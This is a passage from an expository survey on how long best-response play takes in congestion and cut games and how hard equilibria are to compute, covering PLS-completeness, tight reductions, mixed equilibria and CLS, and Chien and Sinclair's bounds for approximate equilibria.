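With 41 players, the longest path in the windmill has 10,231 moves. But if the central player moves first from the same starting state, the game reaches an equilibrium in one move. Cohen and colleagues prove that if removing one player leaves only separate stars (graphs in which everyone is linked to one centre and to nobody else), as it does in the windmill, then some path from any starting state has at most $3N - 1$ moves. So these games have the is-exp property but not the all-exp property.

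Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, use *pathwidth* to find out when every path can be long. Pathwidth is roughly the number of players one has to keep track of while working through the game from one end to the other. To define it, one lists sets of players so that players who share a payoff table appear together in at least one set, and each player appears only in consecutive sets. The pathwidth is one less than the size of the largest set, in the list that makes that size as small as possible. A line has pathwidth 1, since the sets can be the pairs of neighbours. Dynamic programming finds an equilibrium quickly whenever the pathwidth is small.

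Kaznatcheev and Volgering show that Michel and Scott's game has pathwidth 4, and construct a two-strategy game with pathwidth 3. Their game has $m$ groups of eight players, and from the starting state it allows only one improving path, with $10(2^m - 1)$ moves. For 160 players, this is 10,485,750 moves. Each group makes ten moves per pass. The next group makes a complete pass after the first four of these moves, and another in the opposite direction after four more.

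Kaznatcheev and Volgering started from an earlier chain of groups, in which play was slow only if the player with the most to gain always moved first. Other orders could be short because several groups could have improving moves at the same time. To prevent this, Kaznatcheev and Volgering added two control players to each group, who block its moves until the group below has finished. One payoff in each group depends on three players at once, whereas Michel and Scott need only payoffs that depend on pairs of players.

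Cohen and colleagues bring these results together for games with two strategies per player. The table gives the worst case for $N$ players, where the shortest path is the shortest one from the least favourable starting state:

| Graph | Longest path | Path if the largest gain goes first | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | order $N^2$ | $2(N-1)$ | $N$ |
| Tree | $N(N+1)/2$ | order $N^2$ | $N$ |
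| Stars after removing one player | exponential | at least order $N^2$ | at most $3N-1$ |
| Pathwidth at most 2 | exponential | exponential | unknown |
| Pathwidth at most 3 | exponential | exponential | exponential |

Kaznatcheev and Volgering conjecture that a path of polynomial length always exists at width 2. They argue that a long path already needs sets of three players, and that blocking every shortcut should take a fourth. Heimann and colleagues point out that the conjecture would be false with five strategies, because their own line has width 1.

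### Choosing one resource, or swapping one at a time

Replacing numbers with their ranks also works in some congestion games. In a single-resource game, each player chooses exactly one resource, such as a server or a supplier. *Fast and Compact* (Ieong, McGrew and colleagues, 2005) proved that play with $n$ players and $k$ resources ends within $n^2k$ improving moves for any delays, even ones that rise and fall as more players join.

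There are at most $nk$ different delays in the game, one for each resource and number of users. A player considering a move compares only the current delay with the delay after joining the other resource. So replacing every delay with its rank among all of them, from 1 to at most $nk$, doesn't change any player's preferences. Rosenthal's potential is then a sum of $n$ whole numbers, each at most $nk$, so it is at most $n^2k$. Every improving move lowers it by at least 1, so there can be at most $n^2k$ moves. For 100 players and 10 servers, the limit is 100,000 moves, even if some delays are a trillion times longer than others.

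Play can still take much longer than one move per player. Ieong and colleagues construct games with $n$ players and enough resources that every best-response sequence takes on the order of $n^2$ moves.

*On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006) extends the argument to players who choose several resources, provided that each player's strategies form the bases of a *matroid*. In a matroid, if we remove any resource from one strategy, we can always replace it with a single resource from any other strategy to get a valid strategy again. For example, a player might choose any three servers from a list of ten, or build a spanning tree, which is a set of links that connects all the points of a network without forming a loop. All of a player's strategies then have the same number of resources, called the rank of the matroid. Play ends within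 $n^2 \cdot m \cdot r$ best responses, where $m$ is the number of resources and $r$ is the largest rank.

When a player in such a game switches to a best response, each dropped resource can be paired with an added one whose delay is no longer, and in at least one pair the added resource's delay is shorter. If a swap made the delay longer, the player could do better by leaving it out. Each comparison is between two individual delays, so ranks preserve it, and the potential calculated from the ranks falls with every best response. The proof does not cover improving moves that are not best responses. Such a move can combine a harmful swap with a more helpful one, and whether it is an improvement overall depends on the sizes of the delays.

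Ackermann and colleagues also show that no weaker condition on the players' strategies is enough. If a player's strategies are not the bases of a matroid, and none of them contains another, there are three resources $a$, $b$ and $c$ for which we can set the other delays so that the player chooses between $a$ alone and both $b$ and $c$. The player then compares one delay with the sum of two, so the ranks of the delays no longer determine which choice is better. If we can choose freely which players share which resources, such choices are enough to build a binary counter. Each digit has one player who stores it and another who, through helpers, makes the lower digits return to 0 when it changes to 1. The counter proves that some best-response sequence is exponentially long, but not that every sequence is.

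Market sharing games can fall on either side of this border, depending on entry costs. Each player has a budget for entering markets, and the players who enter a market split its revenue equally. If all markets cost the same to enter, a player can choose any set of markets up to a fixed number, and best-response play takes a number of steps that is at most $n^2 m$ times the largest number of markets a player can afford. If entry costs differ, a player may have to choose between one expensive market and several cheap ones. Ackermann and colleagues show that best-response sequences can then be exponentially long.

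### Routes through a network

Drivers often choose between a direct road and a route made of two roads, so they compare one delay with the sum of two. Routes therefore do not generally form a matroid, but best-response dynamics can still converge quickly if the network is simple and every driver has the same start and destination.

Fotakis (2008), in *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths*, proved this for extension-parallel networks. The simplest of these is a single road. Adding a single road before or after an extension-parallel network gives another, as does putting two such networks side by side between the same endpoints. If delays never fall as more drivers join a road, every best-response sequence on these networks ends within $n$ moves, where $n$ is the number of drivers. The key lemma is that when one driver switches to a best response, every driver who already had a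 best route still has one. Each driver therefore moves at most once.

Ackermann and colleagues build their counter from players who each choose between one resource and two. A direct road beside a route of two roads offers the same choice, yet it is an extension-parallel network. In the counter, different players choose between different sets of resources, which overlap in a carefully arranged way. That arrangement is impossible when everyone chooses between the same few roads.

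On more complicated networks, play can be slow even when all drivers have the same endpoints. Ackermann and colleagues prove that some of these symmetric games have a starting state from which every best-response sequence is exponentially long. They start from an asymmetric network game with this property, in which driver $i$ travels from $s_i$ to $t_i$. They add a common start, with a new road to each $s_i$, and a common destination, with a new road from each $t_i$. A new road has no delay with one user, but with two or more its delay exceeds that of any route in the old network. At first, each driver uses the new roads to their own $s_i$ and from their own $t_i$. No driver gains by joining another on a new road, so they all behave as they did in the original game.

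Although play is slow in these symmetric games, Fabrikant and colleagues had already shown how to find an equilibrium quickly, as long as delays never fall with more users. Their method replaces each road with $n$ parallel lanes, each with room for one driver. The first lane has the road's delay for one user, the second its delay for two users, and so on. The method then sends $n$ drivers through the lanes so that the sum of the delays on the lanes used is as small as possible. This is a standard problem called minimum-cost flow, and fast algorithms exist for it. Since the lanes with shorter delays fill up first, the sum is Rosenthal's potential, and its minimum is an equilibrium. In the game with three travellers and five roads, the minimum is 15, with two travellers going through X and one through Y, which is also where best-response play ended.

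### Sharing the cost of a road

Delays in a congestion game can also fall as more players join. In fair cost sharing, the users of a network link split its fixed cost $c$ equally, so each of $k$ users pays $c/k$. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues study players who share costs this way to connect their endpoints in a network.

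If each player needs only one link, the $n^2k$ limit for single-resource games applies, since it holds for any delays. Combining falling and rising costs can slow play down a little. Feldman and Tamir, in *Convergence of Best-Response Dynamics in Games with Conflicting Congestion Effects*, consider identical jobs that choose between identical machines. A job on a machine with $x$ jobs has cost $x + B/x$, where $B$ is the cost of running the machine. The number of moves grows at most in proportion to the number of jobs when only one part of the cost is present, but it can grow faster when both are. However, if the job with the highest cost among those that can gain always moves next, play with $n \geq 4$ jobs ends within $3n/2 - 3$ moves.

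Play can take exponentially many steps here too when players need several links. Anshelevich and colleagues constructed a binary counter from a network design game, and Ackermann and colleagues modelled their own counter on it. The argument from ranks no longer applies because players choose whole paths, so one link can again compete with several others.

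## Is an exact equilibrium hard to find by any method?

An equilibrium can be easy to find even when play is slow to reach it. Dynamic programming quickly solves the line games of Heimann and colleagues, and a minimum-cost flow solves routing games in which all drivers share the same endpoints, although play in both can take exponentially many moves. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, makes the same point with linear programming. The simplex method improves its solution at every step and can take exponentially many steps under many rules for choosing the next step, but other algorithms solve the same problems in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for congestion games in general, and there is evidence that none exists.

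### The class PLS

The evidence comes from a class of problems called PLS, for "polynomial local search", which David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined in 1988. A problem belongs to PLS if polynomial-time algorithms exist for three tasks:

1. Produce some starting solution.
2. Compute the value of any solution.
3. Given a solution, find a neighbouring solution with a better value, or report that there is none.

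The goal is to find any solution without a better neighbour. In a congestion game, the solutions are the states, the value is Rosenthal's potential, and two states are neighbours if they differ in one player's strategy. The search can start from any state, the potential is computed by summing delays, and an improving move leads to a better neighbour. In a road network, a driver may have exponentially many routes, but a shortest-path algorithm finds the best one.

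Each task is fast, but the definition of PLS doesn't limit how many times local search may have to repeat the third. An algorithm can solve the problem without making improving moves, so a hardness result for PLS applies to every method.

A *reduction* from one problem in PLS to another is a pair of fast procedures. One turns each instance of the first problem into an instance of the second, and the other turns any answer to that second instance back into an answer to the first. A fast algorithm for the second problem then also solves the first. A problem in PLS is *PLS-complete* if every problem in PLS reduces to it, so a fast algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would solve every problem in PLS, including local search versions of the travelling salesman problem and of graph partitioning. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding a pure Nash equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete.

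Finding the best equilibrium can be hard even in games where best-response play reaches an equilibrium quickly. For example, Ackermann and colleagues show that when players build spanning trees, finding the equilibrium with the lowest total cost is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly.

### From clauses to resources

Fabrikant and colleagues start from a problem about true-or-false variables. An instance is a list of clauses, each with a weight and three variables. A clause is satisfied if its variables are not all equal, and the task is to find an assignment in which no change to a single variable raises the total satisfied weight. Yannakakis and Schaffer had already proved this problem PLS-complete. The reduction to a congestion game has three steps:

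1. Each variable becomes a player.
2. Each clause of weight $w$ becomes two resources, one for "true" and one for "false". Each has delay 0 with one or two users and delay $w$ with three.
3. Each player has two strategies. One consists of the "true" resources of all the clauses that contain the player's variable, and the other of the "false" resources of the same clauses.

Suppose a clause of weight 5 has variables $x$, $y$ and $z$. If all three are true, the clause's "true" resource has three users, each with a cost of 5, and contributes 0 + 0 + 5 = 5 to the potential. If $x$ switches to false, the "true" resource has two users and the "false" resource has one, so the users' costs and the contribution to the potential both drop to 0.

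Now we add a second clause, of weight 3, with variables $x$, $u$ and $v$, where $u$ and $v$ are false. When $x$ switches to false, its cost on the first clause drops from 5 to 0, but it becomes the third user of the second clause's "false" resource and incurs a cost of 3 there. Its total cost falls from 5 to 3, as does the total unsatisfied weight. Then $u$ can switch to true, which leaves both clauses satisfied.

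The potential always equals the total unsatisfied weight, so a move is an improvement exactly when it raises the satisfied weight. The equilibria are therefore the assignments that no single change improves. Clauses with two variables, which are the edges of a cut game, work the same way, with delay $w$ for two users.

The game is asymmetric because each player has different strategies. To make it symmetric, Fabrikant and colleagues create one new resource for each player and add it to all of that player's strategies. The new resource has delay 0 with one user and a huge delay with more than one. They then let every player choose from all the players' strategies. In an equilibrium each new resource has exactly one user, so exactly one player uses each original player's strategy set, and it doesn't matter which player uses which set.

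The trick fails in road networks because, if all drivers share a start and destination, a driver can enter at one original driver's start and leave at another's destination. An equilibrium of the new game therefore need not correspond to one of the old game. This is why symmetric network games can be easy to solve even though finding an equilibrium in asymmetric ones is PLS-complete.

Chien and Sinclair show that finding an exact equilibrium is still PLS-complete without a huge delay for a second user. They change the clause delays from 0, 0 and $w$ to $w$, $w$ and $2w$. Both strategies of a player involve the same clauses, so this adds the same amount to the delay of each. They give each of the new resources delay $D$ for one user and $2D$ for more, where $D$ is larger than any total delay a player could incur on the clause resources. With these changes, an extra user never more than doubles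 a resource's delay.

### Tight reductions

An ordinary reduction preserves hardness, but it need not preserve the length of play, since the new game might have shortcuts that the original problem lacks. Yannakakis and Schaffer therefore introduced *tight* reductions. Ganian, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima*, give the definition in terms of a set of states of the new game, which we can think of as checkpoints:

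- Every equilibrium of the new game is a checkpoint.
- For every solution of the original problem, one can quickly construct a checkpoint that translates back to it.
- If improving moves lead from one checkpoint to another without passing a third, the two corresponding solutions of the original problem are either the same or one improving step apart.

Play that starts at a checkpoint must end at one, and the checkpoints it visits correspond to a complete improving path in the original problem. Play therefore takes at least as many moves as that path has steps. If every complete improving path from some solution is exponentially long, then every sequence of moves from the corresponding checkpoint to an equilibrium is too.

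In the clause reduction, every state can serve as a checkpoint, because each move changes exactly one variable. Other reductions need many moves to imitate one step, as in *PLS-complete problems with lexicographic cost functions* (2025), where a change to one input of a logic circuit becomes a long series of changes to the variables of a satisfiability problem.

Tight reductions also show that it is PSPACE-complete to find an equilibrium that improving moves can reach from a given starting state of a congestion game. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it is much larger than NP.

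It is a theorem, with no unproven assumptions, that some games force exponentially long play. The claim that no polynomial-time algorithm finds an equilibrium in every congestion game is true only if some problem in PLS has no such algorithm. Ganian and colleagues describe this assumption as widely believed, but proving it would also prove that P and NP are different, because anyone can quickly check whether a solution has a better neighbour. NP-hardness is unlikely to provide stronger evidence, because, as Yannakakis explains, no problem in PLS can be NP-hard unless NP equals coNP, which would mean that every "no" answer to a problem in NP also has a short proof.

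Ganian and colleagues also study a task in between, in which an algorithm must output a local optimum and a sequence of improving steps that leads to it. No algorithm can always do this in polynomial time, because some sequences are too long to write down. But the task can be hard even when a short sequence exists. They show that finding a nearby local optimum is hard, under a standard assumption, for two local search problems, one about choosing unconnected vertices in a graph and one about logic circuits.

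They also prove a positive result, which covers cut games because a circuit can compute which edges are cut. If the number of distinct weights is fixed, local search takes polynomial time, however large the weights are. The proof replaces the weights with much smaller numbers that preserve the relevant comparisons, as ranks do in single-resource games.

### Threshold games and road networks

Fabrikant and colleagues also proved PLS-completeness for asymmetric road networks, but their proof reworks one of the most complicated reductions in the field. Ackermann and colleagues found a much simpler proof that uses *threshold games*, in which each player has only two strategies. The player can stay out and use a private resource with a fixed delay, called the threshold, or go in and use a set of shared resources. The proof uses a version in which at most two players can use each shared resource.

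A cut game can be turned into a threshold game by making each edge of weight $w$ a shared resource with delay 0 for one user and $w$ for two. A player who stays out has a fixed delay, the threshold, equal to half the total weight of the player's edges. A player who goes in has a delay equal to the total weight of the player's edges to others who are in, so going in is better exactly when this is less than the threshold. The players who are in form one side of the cut and those who are out form the other. Each move reduces the player's delay by exactly half the improvement the same move gives in the cut game.

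In the triangle with weights 3 between $a$ and $b$, 2 between $b$ and $c$, and 1 between $a$ and $c$, the thresholds of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 2, 2.5 and 1.5. If all three players are in, their costs are 4, 5 and 3. When $b$ goes out, its cost falls from 5 to 2.5. The costs of $a$ and $c$ each fall to 1, which is below their thresholds, so play stops.

Ackermann and colleagues next turn the threshold game into a road network. For $n$ players, the network is a grid with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, whose roads lead only right or down. Driver $i$ starts at the left end of row $i$ and wants to reach the bottom of column $i$. Roads down have no delay, and each road to the right in row $i$ has delay $i \cdot D$, where $D$ is the sum of all delays in the threshold game. Driver $i$ has to go right $i-1$ times, and roads to the right have longer delays in lower rows, so the best route through the grid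 goes right along row $i$ and then straight down column $i$.

With these routes, any two drivers meet at exactly one crossing, and that crossing gets the delay of the resource they share in the threshold game. Each driver also has a direct road, with a delay equal to the driver's threshold plus the fixed delay of the grid route. For the triangle, $D$ is 12:

| Driver | Fixed delay of grid route | Delay if all three use the grid | Direct road |
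|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, row 1 | 0 | 0 + 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 |
| $b$, row 2 | 24 | 24 + 3 + 2 = 29 | 26.5 |
| $c$, row 3 | 2 × 36 = 72 | 72 + 2 + 1 = 75 | 73.5 |

The drivers can save 2, 2.5 and 1.5 by taking their direct roads, the same amounts as in the threshold game. Both steps of the reduction are tight, so best-response dynamics can take exponentially many steps in road networks too.

Finding an exact equilibrium is still hard when delays are linear. Suppose the delay of a shared resource is $w$ times its number of users, so $w$ for one user and $2w$ for two. This raises a player's delay from going in by the total weight of the player's edges, whatever the others do, and raising the threshold by the same amount restores the original choice. Yannakakis notes that finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete even in network games with linear delays.

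Overlay networks qualify the result that play is fast when players build spanning trees. In these networks, each link of a player's tree is a route through an underlying network. Each player still solves a spanning tree problem, but links of different players can share roads. Ackermann and colleagues show that finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete even with three points per player.

### How many neighbours a hard cut game needs

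Yannakakis and Schaffer's hard cut games include players with very many neighbours. *Settling the Complexity of Local Max-Cut (Almost) Completely* (Elsässer and Tscheuschner, 2010) shows that finding an exact equilibrium in a cut game is PLS-complete even when each player has at most five neighbours.

Elsässer and Tscheuschner first make every player with more than five neighbours a comparator. Such a player's neighbours come in pairs with equal edge weights, and each pair's edges are at least twice as heavy as those of the next pair. If the two neighbours in a pair are on opposite sides, their edges cancel out. The heaviest pair whose members are on the same side therefore determines the player's side, just as the first differing digit determines which of two binary numbers is larger. If all the pairs cancel out, one lighter edge determines it. They then replace a comparator with $m$ pairs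 by $4m - 1$ players who have at most five neighbours each and whose sides in equilibrium encode the comparator's side. Their result also means that finding an exact equilibrium in congestion games is hard even if no strategy contains more than five resources.

Play is always fast with three neighbours, so only the case of four is unresolved. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (January 2026) and Heimann and colleagues (October) both describe it as open. Michel and Scott's slow game doesn't settle the question, because its pathwidth is low enough for dynamic programming to find an equilibrium quickly.

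### Do mixed strategies help?

So far, each player has had to choose a single strategy. In a *mixed* equilibrium, players may choose at random, and no player can lower their expected cost by changing their probabilities. Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, so finding a mixed equilibrium is no harder than finding a pure one.

A mixed equilibrium is sometimes much easier to find than a pure one. In any cut game, it is a mixed equilibrium for every player to choose a side by tossing a fair coin. Each player then expects half the weight of their edges to be cut whichever side they choose, so nobody can gain by changing. The same method works in the road networks above if each driver tosses a coin between the grid route and the direct road. The examples in which pure equilibria are hard to find therefore don't show that mixed equilibria are hard to find.

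John Nash proved that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, using a theorem about fixed points of continuous functions. The corresponding class of problems is PPAD. A typical PPAD problem involves a huge directed graph in which every point has at most one edge in and one edge out, so it consists of separate lines and loops. The task is to find an end of some line, given the start of one. Following the line always works but can take exponentially long. Finding a mixed equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete.

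Finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is in both PPAD and PLS, because either Nash's theorem or the potential can be used to prove that one exists. This suggested that the problem might be easier than the hardest problems in either class. In 2011, Constantinos Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced a class for such problems called CLS ("continuous local search"). A typical CLS problem is to find a point where gradient descent stops because small steps downhill on a smooth function no longer make progress. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani later proved that CLS is exactly the overlap of PPAD and PLS.

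Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is complete for this overlap. They translate gradient descent on a square into a game. Let $\phi$ be the function to be maximised. One team of players chooses a point $x$ in the square, another chooses a point $y$, and everyone receives

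$$-\|x - y\|^2 + \varepsilon\,\phi(x),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small. The first term rewards the teams for staying close together. The best reply to a random choice is to play near its average, so neither team randomises over widely separated points. If $\phi$ increases in some direction, the first team can gain by moving a short distance $t$ that way, because the gain is proportional to $t$ and the loss only to $t^2$. So the teams can be in equilibrium only near a point where gradient descent would stop.

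Much of the proof constructs this game from players with few strategies each. If each player chose one binary digit of a coordinate, moving from 0111 to 1000 would require four players to switch at once. Babichenko and Rubinstein add a player who can override the last digits, so one switch is enough.

Their game needs payoffs that depend on five players at a time, and it is not a road network. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan removed both limitations in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (September 2026). They proved that finding a mixed equilibrium is CLS-complete in road networks where each road's delay is a constant times its number of users. They proved the same for games where each player has two strategies and receives a shared payoff with each neighbour.

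The main obstacle was that the original problem contains squares of variables, whereas the potential of a game with pairwise payoffs contains products of different players' probabilities but no squares. The proof replaces each square with the product of two copies of the variable. The copies can differ at equilibrium, so the proof adds control players so that a solution can still be recovered. If some control player randomises, a pair of copies agrees and gives a solution. If none does, the control players' choices solve a discrete version of the original problem, which also gives a solution. A variant of Ackermann and colleagues' grid then turns the game into a road network.

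Allowing mixed strategies therefore moves the problem from PLS to a smaller class, CLS, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for CLS either. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan cite earlier work showing that CLS is hard under cryptographic assumptions.

### When players know only their own payoffs

Another measure of difficulty is the number of bits that players must exchange to find an equilibrium when each knows only their own payoffs. Lower bounds on this number hold however much computing power the players have, so they don't depend on any unproven assumption about PLS.

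Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour showed in 2010 that players may need to exchange exponentially many bits to find a pure equilibrium when the potential only has to change in the same direction as the mover's payoff. *The Communication Complexity of Local Search* (2018) extends this result to exact potentials. But checking a proposed equilibrium takes very little communication, because each player only has to report whether they can gain by moving.

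Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, proved lower bounds on the communication needed to find an equilibrium, even a mixed one. In the worst case, $n$ players with two strategies each must exchange at least $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$ bits, for some constant $c > 0$. Two players with $N$ strategies each must exchange at least $N^c$ bits, again for some $c > 0$, and best-response play reaches an equilibrium with roughly $N$ bits.

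These bounds limit every rule of play in which players react only to their own payoffs and the others' past actions. Each round reveals only a little information, so a rule that always reached an equilibrium quickly would also let players find one by communicating few bits.

However, the bounds concern games with exponentially large payoff tables. When each of the $n$ players has two strategies, a player's payoff can be different in each of the $2^n$ states. In a cut game, the players could announce all their edge weights using only a polynomial number of bits, and the remaining difficulty would be computing the equilibrium.

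### Equilibria that allow for mistakes

Some equilibria depend on players never making mistakes. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if they both choose A and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither can gain by moving alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if the other player might choose A by mistake, A is the better choice. A *perfect* equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975, is one that can still hold when every player makes every possible mistake with some tiny probability.

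*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a pure perfect equilibrium of a compactly described potential game is PLS-complete, so it is essentially no harder than finding an ordinary pure equilibrium. The paper also shows that in some games ordinary best-response play takes exponentially longer than play in which everyone responds as if the others might make mistakes, while in other games the reverse is true.

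In the games where allowing for mistakes slows play down, three players represent each vertex of a slow cut game, and the majority decides the vertex's side. A small penalty applies when two or more groups of three disagree internally. In ordinary play, a single member of a united group can't change the majority and has no reason to move, so play stops soon after almost all groups are united. But if another member might vote the wrong way by mistake, each vote has a small chance of deciding the majority. The players then vote for the side that is better in the cut game, and play can take exponentially many moves.

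To get the opposite result, Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues add two players, who each choose between $d$ and $e$, to a slow cut game. If both choose $e$, everyone receives a large reward, plus a bonus for each player on the left side of the cut. If both start at $d$, neither gains by switching alone, and in ordinary play the other players go through the long sequence of moves. If each allows for the other choosing $e$ by mistake, both switch to $e$. Everyone else then moves to the left, and play ends after polynomially many moves.

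## Does play become fast if players ignore small gains?

Exact equilibria are hard to find in general, but players in the slow games gain almost nothing from many of their moves. In Michel and Scott's game, for instance, one player moves to save a single unit out of more than five billion. If players ignore such gains, play can stop much earlier, at an approximate equilibrium. How early it stops depends on whether the threshold for ignoring a gain is a fixed amount or a percentage of each player's cost.

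### A fixed minimum gain

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and players move only if they gain more than $\varepsilon$. We can get from any state to any other by changing the players' strategies one at a time, with at most one change per player. Each change alters that player's payoff by at most 1, so it alters the potential by at most 1. The highest and lowest values of the potential therefore differ by at most $n$, the number of players. Since each move during play raises the potential by more than $\varepsilon$, play stops within $n/\varepsilon$ moves. With 100 players and a threshold of 0.01, the limit is 10,000 moves.

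This limit holds for every exact potential game and every order of moves. Babichenko and Rubinstein use it to explain why their lower bounds on communication can't extend to much coarser approximations.

In some games, the potential has a much smaller range. When entrants split a market's value $v$ equally, a market with $k$ entrants contributes $v(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k)$ to the potential. If the markets are worth 1 in total, the potential with 100 players is at most $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/100$, or about 5.19. With a threshold of 0.01, play stops within 518 moves. The sum grows like the logarithm of the number of players. *Regression Equilibrium* (2019) proves a limit of the same form on the number of moves, on the order of $(\log N)/\varepsilon$, for a game in which $N$ players compete by choosing prediction rules.

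An additive threshold is weak when costs differ greatly in size. In Michel and Scott's game with 84 players, the largest cost any player could have is about 25.8 billion, the total weight of $w_1$'s two edges. If we divide all costs by this number to put them between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.01 corresponds to about 258 million of the original units. Each of the 58 players on the lowest eight levels has edges with a total weight below that, so these players would never move. An additive 0.01-equilibrium therefore puts no condition on more than two thirds of the players. A threshold low enough for every player to respond to a gain of one unit would raise the limit to about 2.2 trillion moves.

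### A minimum percentage gain

With a relative threshold, players move only if they can cut their own cost by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$. Play would be fast if the player with the highest cost could always make such a move. As long as delays never fall with more users, the potential $\Phi$ is at most the sum of the $n$ players' costs, so the highest cost is at least $\Phi/n$. Each move would then lower the potential by more than a fraction $\varepsilon/n$ of its value.

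However, the player with the highest cost may have nothing better to switch to, while players with low costs keep moving and hardly lower the potential. Chien and Sinclair proved that this can't go on for long if the game meets two conditions:

- The game is symmetric, so all players have the same strategies to choose from.
- Every resource has a *bounded jump*, meaning that one more user multiplies its delay by at most a fixed factor $\gamma$. In symbols, $d_r(k+1) \le \gamma\, d_r(k)$ for every number of users $k \geq 1$.

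The second condition allows delays that rise steeply. A delay proportional to the number of users has $\gamma = 2$, because the second user doubles it and each later user increases it by a smaller factor. A delay proportional to the cube of the number of users has $\gamma = 8$. Even a delay that doubles with every extra user has $\gamma = 2$. But the condition rules out a resource that has zero delay for one user and a positive delay for two.

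Suppose that the player who can make the largest percentage saving always moves next, that delays are whole numbers and that no player's cost is ever more than $C$. Chien and Sinclair's theorem then gives

$$\text{number of moves} \le \frac{n\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,\ln(nC),$$

rounded up to a whole number.

### Why the theorem holds

The main idea is that other players could copy the mover. Suppose player $i$ moves next and lowers their cost from $c_i$ to $c_i'$, and let $c_j$ be the current cost of any other player $j$.

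1. Since the game is symmetric, $j$ could switch to $i$'s new strategy instead. On the resources that $i$ would newly join, $j$ would pay no more than $i$ would. On the resources that $i$ already uses, $j$ might be an extra user and pay up to $\gamma$ times as much. So $j$'s new cost would be at most $\gamma c_i'$.
2. Player $i$ moves next because nobody can make a larger percentage saving. Copying therefore can't reduce $j$'s cost by a larger percentage than the move reduces $i$'s, so $\gamma c_i'/c_j \ge c_i'/c_i$. This means that $c_j \le \gamma c_i$, so the mover's cost is at least $1/\gamma$ of the highest cost.
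3. The potential is at most the sum of all costs, and therefore at most $\gamma n c_i$. Player $i$ saves more than $\varepsilon c_i$, so each move lowers the potential by more than a share $\varepsilon/(\gamma n)$.

The potential starts at no more than $nC$. After $t$ moves, it is less than

$$nC\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma n}\right)^t \le nC\, e^{-\varepsilon t/(\gamma n)}.$$

Since it is a whole number and can't fall below zero, this gives the limit in the theorem.

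With 100 players, $\gamma = 2$, a threshold of 10 per cent and costs of up to a million, the limit is $2{,}000 \times \ln(10^8)$, or about 36,800 moves. If costs could reach a trillion, the limit would rise only to about 64,500.

The theorem doesn't contradict the examples of exponentially long play, because its limit on the number of moves grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. When costs are whole numbers of at most $C$, every improving move saves at least $1/C$ of the player's cost, so we would need $\varepsilon$ to be less than $1/C$ to be sure that play ends at an exact equilibrium. In the example with costs of up to a million, this raises the limit to about 3.7 billion moves. In general, the limit for such an $\varepsilon$ is exponential in the number of digits in $C$.

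### Who moves next

Chien and Sinclair prove the same limit for two other rules for choosing who moves next among the players who can save more than the threshold. Under one rule, the player with the largest absolute saving moves next, and under the other, the player with the highest current cost does.

Suppose the player who can make the largest absolute saving moves, and let $h$ be the player with the highest cost, $c_h$. If $h$ can save more than a share $\varepsilon$ of $c_h$, the mover saves at least as much, so more than $\varepsilon c_h$. If $h$ can't, then copying the mover wouldn't save $h$ more than that share either, so $c_h$ is less than $\gamma$ times the mover's cost. In both cases, the potential falls by at least a share $\varepsilon/(\gamma n)$.

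No rule for choosing the next player is necessary, as long as everyone gets a turn at least once in every $T$ steps. Players who can't save enough pass when their turn comes. The limit is then

$$\frac{n(\gamma+1)}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\,\ln(nC) \cdot T$$

turns, with the part before $T$ rounded up. If the 100 players in the example take turns in a fixed order, $T$ is 100 and the limit is about 6.1 million turns, including those on which players pass. Without the condition on turns, players with low costs could keep moving while a player with a high cost waited indefinitely.

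To prove this, Chien and Sinclair follow the player $h$ who has the highest cost at the start of a round of $T$ steps. If $h$'s cost falls before $h$'s turn, other players must have left resources that $h$ uses. The first player to leave each of these resources had a cost of at least the resource's original delay, and reduced that cost by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ by moving. So the potential has fallen by at least $\varepsilon$ times the drop in $h$'s cost.

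If $h$ can move when its turn comes, this move and the earlier ones together lower the potential by at least $\varepsilon$ times $h$'s original cost. If $h$ can't move, then every other player's cost is at least $(1-\varepsilon)/\gamma$ times $h$'s, since otherwise $h$ could save enough to move by copying a player with a lower cost. The last player to move before $h$'s turn, or the first to move after it, therefore has a fairly high cost and lowers the potential by a substantial amount. Unless play has already ended, each round lowers the potential by at least a fraction $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/((\gamma+1)n)$ of its value.

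### Players with different thresholds

Some players may care about smaller savings than others do. Suppose, in the same example, 99 players move for any saving above 0.1 per cent, while one player moves only for a saving above 10 per cent. The player with the largest percentage saving again goes first. The lower threshold raises the limit on the total number of moves to about 4.1 million. One might expect the tolerant player to keep reacting to these moves.

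Chien and Sinclair prove that this doesn't happen. If $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the highest threshold of any player, then players with thresholds of at least $\varepsilon$ can have a move available at most

$$\frac{n\gamma}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon_{\max})}\,\ln(nC)$$

times, however low the other players' thresholds are. For the tolerant player, this is about 40,900 times. The result also holds if the player with the largest absolute saving goes first, but it can fail if the player with the highest cost does.

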